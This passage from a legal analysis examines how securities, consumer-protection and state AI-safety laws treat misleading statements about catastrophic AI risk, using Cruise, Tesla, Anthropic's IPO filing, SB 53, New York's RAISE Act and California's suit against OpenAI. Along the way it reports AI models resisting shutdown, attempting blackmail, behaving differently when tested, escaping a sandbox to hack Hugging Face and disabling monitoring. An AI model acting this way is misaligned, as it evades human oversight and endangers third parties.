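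In February 2026 she released GM, Barra and two other executives from the remaining claims, which concerned statements about Cruise's readiness to run a commercial taxi service. Investors had adequately alleged that some of them were misleading, but people at Cruise had made those statements, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports.

### Tesla's forecasts and safety claims

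Tesla's investors made similar claims in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* and lost. They objected to statements that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made between 2019 and 2023 about how safe the company's driving software was, what it could do, and when it would drive without human help.

A federal trial judge in California dismissed the suit against Tesla in September 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's roundup of cases, *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025). The PSLRA's safe harbor protected the forecasts about timing, because Tesla had given meaningful warnings or because investors hadn't shown that Musk knew the forecasts were false. Tesla had earlier settled with the SEC and accepted an order not to violate a rule on disclosure controls, but it kept the safe harbor because the judge held that this was not an antifraud rule.

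The judge treated claims that the technology was "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as puffery. She found Musk's claim that safety "bears out in the statistics" specific enough to be actionable, but held that the investors hadn't shown it was false. The research and crash reports they cited came from different times and didn't contradict the claim that the technology was safer than ordinary driving.

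The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on the safe harbor. It held in an unpublished ruling, *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, that investors had shown neither falsity nor scienter. Tesla had told customers that its software needed "a fully attentive driver," so Musk's safety claims compared a driver who used it with one who didn't. At least four of the eight forecasts were clearly opinions, and investors hadn't shown that Musk didn't believe them. Tesla's warnings that the technology was complex and still evolving also made it less likely that he meant to deceive anyone, so warnings can help a company even when a court doesn't reach the safe harbor.

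The investors also had letters to the California DMV in which Tesla seemed less optimistic than Musk. The letters didn't help, because they dated from late 2020 and March 2021, after some of the forecasts, and concerned only one feature, for driving on city streets. Tesla also hadn't told the DMV that Musk's timeline was impossible, only that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement." The letters would have been far more damaging if Tesla had admitted in them that nobody at the company thought the timeline possible.

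Kumar had written in the Cruise ruling that the complaint against Tesla didn't identify documents that would have shown Musk his claims were false, while the complaint against Cruise described several reports that Vogt and West had received.

### Which statements led to liability?

| Statement | Kind of claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vale: our dams have stability certificates | Compliance | Settled with the SEC |
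| BP: we are making progress on the panel's recommendations | Progress on a checkable list | Survived dismissal, but no class |
| BP: the well is leaking 5,000 barrels a day | Estimate of a present fact | Class allowed; settled |
| BP: we are committed to safety | Aspiration | Dismissed |
| Cruise: our taxis are Level 4 | Compliance with a technical standard | Survived against Cruise and two executives |
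| Cruise: the taxi stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Half-truth about a past event | Survived against Cruise and Vogt |
| Cruise: our taxis are fully driverless | Present fact, true as defined | Dismissed |
| Tesla: our cars are absurdly safe | Puffery | Dismissed |
| Tesla: full autonomy is coming soon | Forecast | Dismissed |

Companies got into legal trouble mostly over claims about the present or past that could be checked against a document, a standard or a measurement. Forecasts and aspirations usually didn't cause such trouble. Even when a claim was specific, investors could win only with evidence that it was false and that a particular executive knew it was false.

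According to Goodwin, investors sued Meta over statements that played down the harm Instagram did to young users. The judge let that part of the case continue because the complaint described extensive internal research showing such harm. She dismissed claims over vaguer statements, such as that Meta had taken "significant steps" against disinformation. AI developers also study the dangers of their own products, and a developer that publishes less alarming conclusions than its researchers reached could face the same kind of suit.

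### Do shareholders just pay other shareholders?

Critics of these suits argue that they mostly move money from one group of shareholders to another. Suppose Calder pays $140 million to settle with the people who bought its shares after the chief executive lied about the testing. The money comes from the company, which belongs to its shareholders. Daniel's sister, who bought before the lie and kept her shares, bears part of the cost and gets nothing. A pension fund that owns 1% of Calder and made 1% of the purchases receives $1.4 million and indirectly pays $1.4 million. After lawyers' fees, it is worse off than if nobody had sued. Insurance may cover some of the settlement, but companies pay for that through their premiums.

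The chief executive may pay nothing herself. The settlement doesn't help the people her company's product injured, and it can leave less money for them. The pedestrian in San Francisco and the families in Brumadinho had to seek compensation in other ways.

The usual reply is that the suits are still worthwhile because they deter lies and uncover facts. Deterrence doesn't depend on who receives the money, as long as the people who decide what to disclose expect to suffer if they lie. The cases above give only limited evidence that the suits deter lies. Vale paid a small fraction of what the collapse cost its shareholders, and under the BP ruling a class can recover very little when a company understates the risk of a rare disaster. Suits against individual executives, such as Vogt, may deter lies even when the payments are small, because they also threaten the person's career and reputation.

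The Cruise suit gathered detailed accounts from former employees, but much of what the public knows about the accident came from the DMV's intervention and from a law firm's report that Cruise released. A suit can force a company to hand over internal documents only if it survives long enough, and the Tesla suit ended before that stage. Private suits are therefore better at uncovering facts when a whistleblower, journalist or regulator has already found some of them.

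### Suits over catastrophic AI risk

Law360 chose the rulings on Cruise, Tesla and the software company GitLab as the defining AI securities decisions of 2025. None was about catastrophic AI risk. It is uncertain whether any investor had filed such a suit by early December 2026, when Anthropic had been listed for only a few weeks. If the earlier cases are a guide, the first such suit to get past a motion to dismiss will probably concern a test result or a claim about a safeguard, even if the probability of a catastrophe is what frightened investors.

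## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

The law treats the same statement differently depending on whether a company is private, registering to sell shares to the public, or already listed. Anthropic published statements about catastrophic AI risk for years as a private company. It had to describe its risks in a registration statement in the fall of 2026, and it has been listed since November 19.

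On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which let SEC staff review the draft before investors saw it. The company made its filing public on October 26, and the SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18. When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total.

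### One sentence in three periods

In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Suppose Calder AI publishes the same sentence about its own models, with specific warnings beside it, three times: in a safety report while it is private, in its IPO registration statement, and in another safety report a year after listing. Then one of its models causes a serious incident, and its share price falls.

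Rule 10b-5 applies even while Calder is private, because it covers any purchase or sale of a security. A venture fund that bought shares in a funding round can sue if Calder lied. But private shares have no efficient market, so the fund can't use the "fraud on the market" presumption and has to prove that it relied on the sentence. Calder doesn't yet report to the SEC, so it can't use the PSLRA's safe harbor and has to defend itself with the bespeaks caution doctrine and the *Omnicare* rules on opinions.

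Once the sentence is in the registration statement, investors can sue under Section 11 without proving intent. *Omnicare* still protects a sincere opinion with a sound basis, but an innocent mistake in the work behind the opinion could expose Calder to a claim. If Calder's reviewers accidentally left out a fifth of the test logs and nobody at the company noticed, Calder would not be liable under Rule 10b-5. Investors could still argue under Section 11 that the sentence misled them about how thoroughly Calder had checked its models.

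A year after listing, Calder can invoke the safe harbor if a judge accepts that the sentence is a forward-looking statement. The safe harbor will then usually protect even a reckless estimate. But listing also makes Calder easier to sue, because anyone who buys at the market price can now join a class action without having read the safety report.

| What happened at Calder | Private company | IPO registration statement | Listed, safe harbor applies | Listed, safe harbor doesn't apply |
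|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, bad luck | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Reviewers accidentally skipped some logs | Not liable | Possibly liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| An executive ignored a warning about the skipped logs | Possibly liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Possibly liable |
| Executives privately thought the risk was significant | Liable to investors who can prove reliance | Liable | Depends on the court | Liable |

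The company's legal risk from an innocent mistake is thus greatest in the registration statement, and its risk from a reckless one may be lowest after listing, when many more people are trading the shares. A cautious lawyer might tell Calder to leave the sentence out of the registration statement and publish it a year later.

The safe harbor excludes statements made "in connection with" an IPO, but Congress didn't specify when that exclusion ends. One possible end date is the last day on which dealers may have to give buyers a prospectus, which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the 25th day after the date of the prospectus. If a judge applied that period to Anthropic and counted from November 18, it would end on December 13. It is therefore unclear whether the safe harbor would cover a risk estimate published by the company in early December.

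### The reach of Section 11

Liability under Section 11 depends on the contents of a registration statement when it took effect. If Anthropic made a mistake in the October filing and fixed it before November 18, investors can't sue under Section 11 over it. They can sue over later additions, such as the November disclosure that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, if that disclosure was false or misleading.

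The price cap limits what investors can recover under Section 11. Suppose Anthropic's shares rise from the $83 offering price to $150, then drop to $100 when investors learn of an error in the registration statement. Nobody has a loss under Section 11, because the shares are still worth more than the offering price. Someone who bought at $150 would need a Rule 10b-5 claim.

Section 11 also has a three-year limit, which in this case runs out in November 2029. If a company badly understates a catastrophic risk that takes five years to appear, investors will probably learn of the error too late to sue under Section 11.

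On the day the offering closed, Anthropic also sold about $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at the same $83 price. Those companies never had a Section 11 claim because Anthropic didn't register the shares it sold them. Ordinary buyers may lose their claim later. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required buyers to show that their own shares came from the registration statement they are suing over, which becomes difficult once insiders start selling unregistered shares on the exchange.

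Investors can also sue the banks that sold the shares. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counted 22 such banks for Anthropic's offering. Because these banks can defend themselves by showing due diligence, they have a reason to question a developer's safety claims before an IPO. But few bankers can judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested.

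Calder's banks might therefore want an outside evaluator to vouch for the sentence about catastrophic risk, since they face a lower legal standard for passages that rest on an expert's authority. The evaluator would have to agree to be named and would take on liability for that passage, which would give a small nonprofit good reason to refuse.

### What Anthropic told investors

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the whole filing is 335 pages long. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told the network that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Most of these disclosures don't include the end of humanity, but Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight. It also said its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail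 to keep running, and might pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate" as they help build their successors.

Anthropic also tied these dangers to its finances, as a risk factor must. It warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An accident at a competitor could also hurt Anthropic, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, because the public and regulators might turn against every developer.

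Some readers thought the company had said too little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complained that existential risk came up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot." He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. An investor couldn't win a suit with this complaint about emphasis, because she would need to identify a particular sentence that was false or that a missing fact made misleading.

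The most promising place to look for misleading statements would be warnings about things that had already happened. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports Anthropic's warning that models could become aware of being tested and change their behavior, making their safety hard to determine. It also says that the warnings about shutdown and blackmail describe these as possibilities, and points out that Claude 4 had attempted blackmail in 2025. Under the Ninth Circuit's rulings on Alphabet and Facebook, a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

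Anthropic seems to have reduced this problem by mentioning some past events. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do. According to IBTimes Australia, it also acknowledged that some models had shown "self-preserving" behavior. It is much safer for a company to say that models have done this in tests than to say that they could. Anthropic had also published a good deal about these behaviors in its safety reports, so an investor would struggle to argue that the market didn't know about them.

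The SEC's staff can also get a company to change what it tells investors. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven drafts and found that the company had cut superlatives and replaced a run-rate figure for revenue per employee with a historical one. He inferred that the staff had asked for these edits, although their letters weren't public yet. Nobody at the SEC reviews a developer's safety report in this way before it comes out. But the lawyer's examples concern sales and growth, and it isn't known whether the staff also questioned what Anthropic wrote about catastrophic risk.

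### Employees' estimates

CBS News and Boston 25 News both quote Anthropic's most alarming warnings, but neither reports that the company gave investors a probability for any of these dangers. Including a number would have been risky because investors could compare it with internal estimates, whereas a warning that something "could" happen is accurate whether the chance is 0.1% or 30%.

Some of the company's employees have been more outspoken. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives." A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

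An investor would have a weak argument that Anthropic misled her by warning of an existential risk without mentioning that its own staff put the probability above 10%. News outlets had reported that estimate more than six weeks before Anthropic published its filing, so the market could take it into account. The estimate also doesn't contradict the filing, since a danger with a probability above 10% is one that "could" occur.

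The estimate was also about AI in general, not about Anthropic's models. Suppose a researcher at Calder thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1% a year. If five developers are equally likely to be responsible, Calder's share is about 0.2% a year. The researcher could sincerely believe the 10% estimate and also sign a report that calls the risk from Calder's current model low.

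One employee's opinion also isn't the company's, and *Omnicare* doesn't require a company to disclose every internal disagreement. The argument would be much stronger if Calder told investors that a catastrophe involving its models was "very unlikely," while most of its risk team said in a confidential survey that the chance was 10% within two years. The survey would cover the same models and period as Calder's statement, and the market wouldn't know about it.

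A chief executive's public remarks are also better evidence than a researcher's, because courts care about what senior officers believed. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within a year AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. If a chief executive gives such warnings in interviews and then signs a reassuring prospectus, investors can cite the interviews as evidence that he didn't believe the prospectus. A company can avoid this conflict by putting the same warnings in its filing, or by keeping its executives from making them in public.

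### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX went public in June 2026, a few months after it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Risk factors filled 38 of the more than 250 pages in its IPO filing. AI is a major part of the company's business and accounted for $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion in capital spending that SpaceX reported for 2025.

SpaceX's risk factor on regulation of its AI products and social network lists many dangers, including deepfakes, bias and "AI deception," and gives specifics about some of them. SpaceX disclosed that authorities were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexual images of children, and that it faced lawsuits over this. It also warned that features such as an "Unhinged" voice mode made harmful output and regulatory trouble more likely.

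The page counts don't show which company was more candid, because an investor can learn more from a short warning that names an actual investigation than from several pages about what AI might do someday.

SpaceX opened its risk factors with an unusual disclaimer that past events appeared only as examples and that it was making no representation about whether any risk had already occurred. This looks like an attempt to prevent suits like the one against Facebook, where investors took "could" to mean that something hadn't happened yet. The disclaimer might persuade a judge who already thinks risk factors are only about the future. I doubt it would help a company that knew of a serious accident but described such accidents as only a possibility, since a general disclaimer doesn't disclose the accident.

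SpaceX's note on forward-looking statements doesn't mention the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, whose safe harbor excludes IPOs. The company instead wrote that its warnings qualify every prediction in the document. Under the bespeaks caution doctrine, this helps SpaceX only where those warnings are specific.

OpenAI remains private, though Semafor reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on its listing. Until it lists, it is in roughly the same position as Anthropic was before the autumn. If OpenAI were still private in a year and both companies published the same forecast, only Anthropic could invoke the safe harbor. But OpenAI would face far fewer potential plaintiffs, and most of them would be large investors who could ask for its internal test results before buying.

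### Can a company stop its shareholders from suing together?

The rules on class actions may matter more than the safe harbor when a company misstates a small risk of disaster. Daniel overpaid by $1 a share because Calder understated its incident risk, which comes to only $100 on his 100 shares. A class of investors who bought 20 million shares would have a claim worth $20 million.

SpaceX's bylaws forbid shareholders from combining their claims in this way. Each shareholder must bring most disputes, including securities claims, individually and without a jury in the Texas Business Court. SpaceX may ask for claims to be joined, but shareholders may not. The company acknowledged to investors that the added cost of pursuing a claim individually could exceed what they recover.

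Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholder claims that the Texas court cannot hear go to arbitration in Houston. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, the Texas court would hear a Section 11 claim, but a Rule 10b-5 claim would go to arbitration because ordinarily only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act. SpaceX maintains that the Texas court can hear both kinds, but concedes that nobody has tested this.

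The bylaws also limit derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Only shareholders who own at least 3% of SpaceX can bring one, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price.

In September 2025 the SEC reversed its policy and announced that a mandatory arbitration clause would no longer hold up a company's registration statement, as Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer* explains. The SEC reasoned that the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and that its own job was to make sure companies disclosed such agreements.

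The ban on class actions in court has weaker legal support than the ban in arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act directly supports only the arbitration ban. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, told Consumer Finance Monitor that a Section 11 suit could be the first real test, because it would go to the Texas court rather than to arbitration. Shareholders could argue there that federal securities law forbids companies from making investors waive their rights.

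Lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, that even if SpaceX wins, it could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. This is more likely after a large loss that affects many wealthy shareholders than after a $1 overpayment.

A class action waiver protects a company more broadly than the safe harbor, which covers only predictions. A waiver makes it harder for shareholders to sue over anything, including a fabricated test result. The waiver doesn't bind the SEC, so if courts enforce such waivers, the agency could be the only plaintiff with a practical reason to pursue a company that lied about a small chance of catastrophe.

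It is unclear whether Anthropic has a similar clause. Press accounts of its risk factors don't mention one, but reporters could easily have passed over it to cover the filing's warnings about blackmail and extinction. Manesh knew of only one other public company, Zion Oil & Gas, that had adopted a comparable arbitration clause since the SEC changed its policy. Institutional investors such as CalPERS, California's public pension fund, have opposed SpaceX's version. If Anthropic is still a Delaware corporation, as it was when founded, it would also face a 2025 Delaware law that restricts clauses keeping securities claims out of the state's courts. Courts haven't decided whether the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that law.

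## What do AI safety and consumer laws do about false statements on catastrophic risk?

State attorneys general can sue a company for lying about catastrophic risk even when no investor has lost money. A California law written for this purpose took effect in January 2026, and New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Broader consumer laws also forbid companies to deceive the public, and California used one to sue OpenAI in November 2026.

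### What California forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, also may not misstate how it is carrying out its safety framework or whether it complies with it.

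The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
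- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage under SB 53, so the law addresses the harm that securities law mostly doesn't. If Calder AI understated the risk of a deadly attack that nobody would trace to its model, it could violate SB 53 without misleading investors about anything material. The Legislature didn't define "materially" or specify whose decisions a false statement must affect. But it wrote the law to inform the public and the government, so a court would have little reason to consider only shareholders.

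The attorney general also doesn't have to show that anyone traded shares, relied on the statement or lost money. If Calder's chief executive privately believes there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and tells the public it is 1%, she can violate SB 53 even if no harm results. This applies whether Calder is private or listed, and whether she made the claim in a safety report or an interview.

But the definition leaves out some important statements. If Calder hides evidence that its model could help someone kill 30 people, it may not have said anything about a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The ban also covers only risk from the developer's own models. A chief executive who dismisses the danger of human extinction from AI in general could argue that she wasn't talking about Calder's models.

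SB 53 also makes it harder for a large developer to stay silent. Each time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. So although Calder may be safer under Rule 10b-5 if it never mentions its testing, California requires it to publish something about the results that is not misleading.

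### Good faith and reasonableness

The ban has an exception for good-faith statements that were also "reasonable under the circumstances." A statement has to meet both conditions, so sincerity alone is not enough. Suppose Calder publishes the sentence that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to a catastrophe:

- The company did careful work, and a catastrophe followed anyway. The exception protects it.
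- Its reviewers accidentally skipped a fifth of the test logs. Calder acted in good faith, so the result depends on whether a reasonable developer would have caught the error.
- An executive ignored a warning about the skipped logs. The exception probably doesn't apply, even if she sincerely believed the sentence.
- Executives privately thought the risk was significant. The exception doesn't apply, however good the warnings beside the sentence were.

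The PSLRA's safe harbor would usually protect a listed company in the third case and might protect it in the fourth, if the sentence counts as forward-looking. It doesn't protect Calder here because it covers only private suits under federal securities law.

SB 53's exception is closer to the SEC's 1979 rules, which protect a prediction made in good faith and with a reasonable basis, but it also covers statements of fact. Calder might report that a model left its sandbox in 3% of tests when the true figure is 13%. The exception can protect the company if the mistake came from a software error that a careful team could have missed. The PSLRA's safe harbor never protects a false test result. SB 53 therefore protects more kinds of statement than the PSLRA, but it holds the speaker to a stricter standard.

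The Legislature didn't specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often require the party claiming an exception to prove that it applies, which here would be the developer.

It is also unclear how a judge would decide whether a 1% estimate was reasonable when experts have no agreed way to make one. A judge could start with the developer's own safety framework, which must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities. The estimate would be hard to defend if the developer had skipped steps it promised to take. Following the framework would be weaker evidence that the estimate was reasonable, because the developer wrote the framework and SB 53 lists the subjects it must address without setting a minimum standard for any of them.

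A large developer also has to comply with its framework. If Calder promises in its framework that filters will screen all traffic, and then turns them off for contractors, it violates SB 53 even if it never claims to have kept the promise. Under securities law, by contrast, a company usually isn't liable for abandoning a plan it sincerely intended to follow when it announced it. SB 53 still allows Calder to weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

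### How the exception got in

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers amended SB 53 "to address opposition concerns," according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 11, 2025, analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

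Without the exception, the ban would have worked somewhat like Section 11, which makes an issuer liable even for an honest and careful mistake. That would have been harsh for risk estimates, which even good researchers often get wrong, so there is a reasonable case for the exception, whatever its motive.

Two other changes made lies harder to detect. Lawmakers dropped a requirement that developers undergo independent audits from 2030, and let them send assessments of the risk from internal use of their models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

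### A penalty of at most $1 million

Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty for a false statement. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

Suppose a false statement lets Calder release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, and there is a 20% chance that the attorney general discovers and proves the lie. The expected penalty is at most $200,000. Under the original cap it would have been $2 million, still far too little to deter the lie. The attorney general could seek more by treating each repetition as a separate violation, but the Legislature didn't specify how to count violations.

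The penalty also applies only to large developers, although the ban on misstating catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but earned little revenue can break the ban without facing a fine under SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law might fill this gap, because it forbids business practices that violate other laws.

Damages in an investor suit can be much larger, such as the $20 million that Calder's buyers overpaid when the company understated its incident risk. But the buyers can recover that money only if the truth comes out and the price falls, a condition that SB 53 doesn't impose.

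### New York dropped the word "knowingly"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. The version lawmakers first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken the law without making a false statement.

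Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the first text with one that largely copies SB 53, with the same two bans on false statements and the same exception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the signed law bans misstating catastrophic risk.

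The attorney general of New York therefore won't have to prove that a developer knew its statement was false. A developer can be liable for an unreasonable statement even if it believed the statement was true. The amendment made the law stricter for careless companies in this respect, but it also greatly reduced the penalties that dishonest companies face. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

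| What the developer did | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Published a reasonable estimate that turned out wrong | No penalty | No penalty |
| Published a careless estimate that it believed | No penalty | Up to $1 million |
| Published an estimate that it knew was false | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |

*The amounts are for a first violation by a large developer.*

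The amended law expressly creates no right for private parties to sue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. Both laws require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can issue rules requiring more information. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

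### Employees' warnings must reach the directors

The Connecticut General Assembly's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), is narrower. Its section on frontier developers covers internal reporting of risks and doesn't ban false statements. By January 1, 2027, each large developer must have a process for employees who work on serious safety risks to report them anonymously. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The penalty for a violation is at most $1,000.

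California already requires much the same. SB 53 also protects these employees from retaliation if they give the state attorney general or a federal authority a well-founded warning.

Connecticut's $1,000 penalty may matter less than the dates on which directors receive the reports. Investors often lose because they can't show what a particular executive knew, as happened with their claims against GM's chief executive in the Cruise case. A company that must report quarterly will find it harder to argue that a specific warning never left the engineering team.

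Both states make an exception for an employee's report that accuses an officer of wrongdoing, which the company doesn't have to share with that officer. So if an engineer at Calder reports that the chief executive is lying about the risk, the chief executive may be the only officer who doesn't receive the report. Investors would then have to prove in some other way that she knew her statements were false.

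### Safety reports as evidence in investor suits

Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that investors can compare a company's statements to regulators with its statements to the market. All three are partners at Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies. They cite the Cruise case, in which the judge compared Cruise's public account of the accident with what regulators had learned.

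Suppose that in February an engineer uses Calder's anonymous process to report that the company's estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe is based on tests that left out the most dangerous tasks. She puts the chance at 10%. Calder shares her report with its officers on March 31 and sends California a summary that mentions the gap in the tests. In April the chief executive tells investors that thorough testing supports the 1% figure. In June a newspaper publishes her report and the summary, and Calder's shares fall.

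Daniel, who bought shares in May, can use the summary to argue that the claim about thorough testing was false. The March 31 report helps him show scienter, because it gives a date by which the chief executive had received the warning. The attorney general could use both documents under SB 53, because together they weaken any claim that the 1% figure was reasonable.

They don't settle the case, because a company can receive a report without reading or believing it, and the engineer may be wrong. If Calder looked into her concern and had good reasons to reject it, the record of that work would help the company. Daniel has a better claim about the testing, which is a matter of fact, than about the 1% estimate.

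His larger problem is getting the documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from California's public records law. A judge could still order Calder to hand over its own copies, but under the PSLRA usually only after the suit has survived a motion to dismiss. In this example, he depends on the newspaper. The new laws will therefore create a lot of evidence that investors can use only after a leak, a whistleblower's complaint or an investigation.

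Documents that developers have to publish are easier to use. In an example from Pao and colleagues, a company's transparency report describes an incident process that covers one family of models, and its chief executive then tells investors that the process covers every system customers build on those models. Anyone can compare the two statements. Pao and colleagues advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "fully," and to document the basis for each claim before making it. That documentation would also give a company better evidence under SB 53 that its statements were reasonable.

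### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including false advertising. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is important to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For a first violation, it typically seeks an order to stop, and a company that breaks the order can face large fines.

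This test works well for claims about a product's safety for its users, but it is less certain to cover claims about catastrophic risk. Suppose Calder falsely advertises that no outside tester has ever got past its safeguards. A bank choosing an AI system for its customer accounts would care about that. If Calder instead lies about the chance that terrorists will use its model to make a weapon, a subscriber might reasonably decide that canceling wouldn't make her any safer. The FTC would have to argue that she would still want to know. It could also argue that the underlying conduct was unfair, which doesn't require proving a false statement.

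On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the subpoenas demanded marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and that the agency planned to make top executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the investigation began in the summer.

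By subpoenaing both marketing materials and incident records, the FTC can compare the two without first having to survive a motion to dismiss, as an investor's lawyer must. A subpoena isn't an accusation, though, and the FTC may never bring a case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

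CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes that law as a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53, and it is unclear whether California has enforced SB 53's ban on false statements against anyone.

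Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta doesn't have to show that a statement concerned a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and he can ask for more than SB 53's capped penalty. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky.

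As part of the case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents were escaping. If OpenAI made that promise, a court can check it against the company's logs, because it is a claim about the company's own conduct. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and security more generally, and the company could defend the vaguer ones as puffery.

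OpenAI's own warnings also appear in the case against it. Bonta pointed out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he described the July attack as foreseeable. He also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had disabled monitoring. Specific warnings like these can protect a company in an investor suit, but in a suit over public safety they can be evidence that it knew about a danger and didn't do enough.

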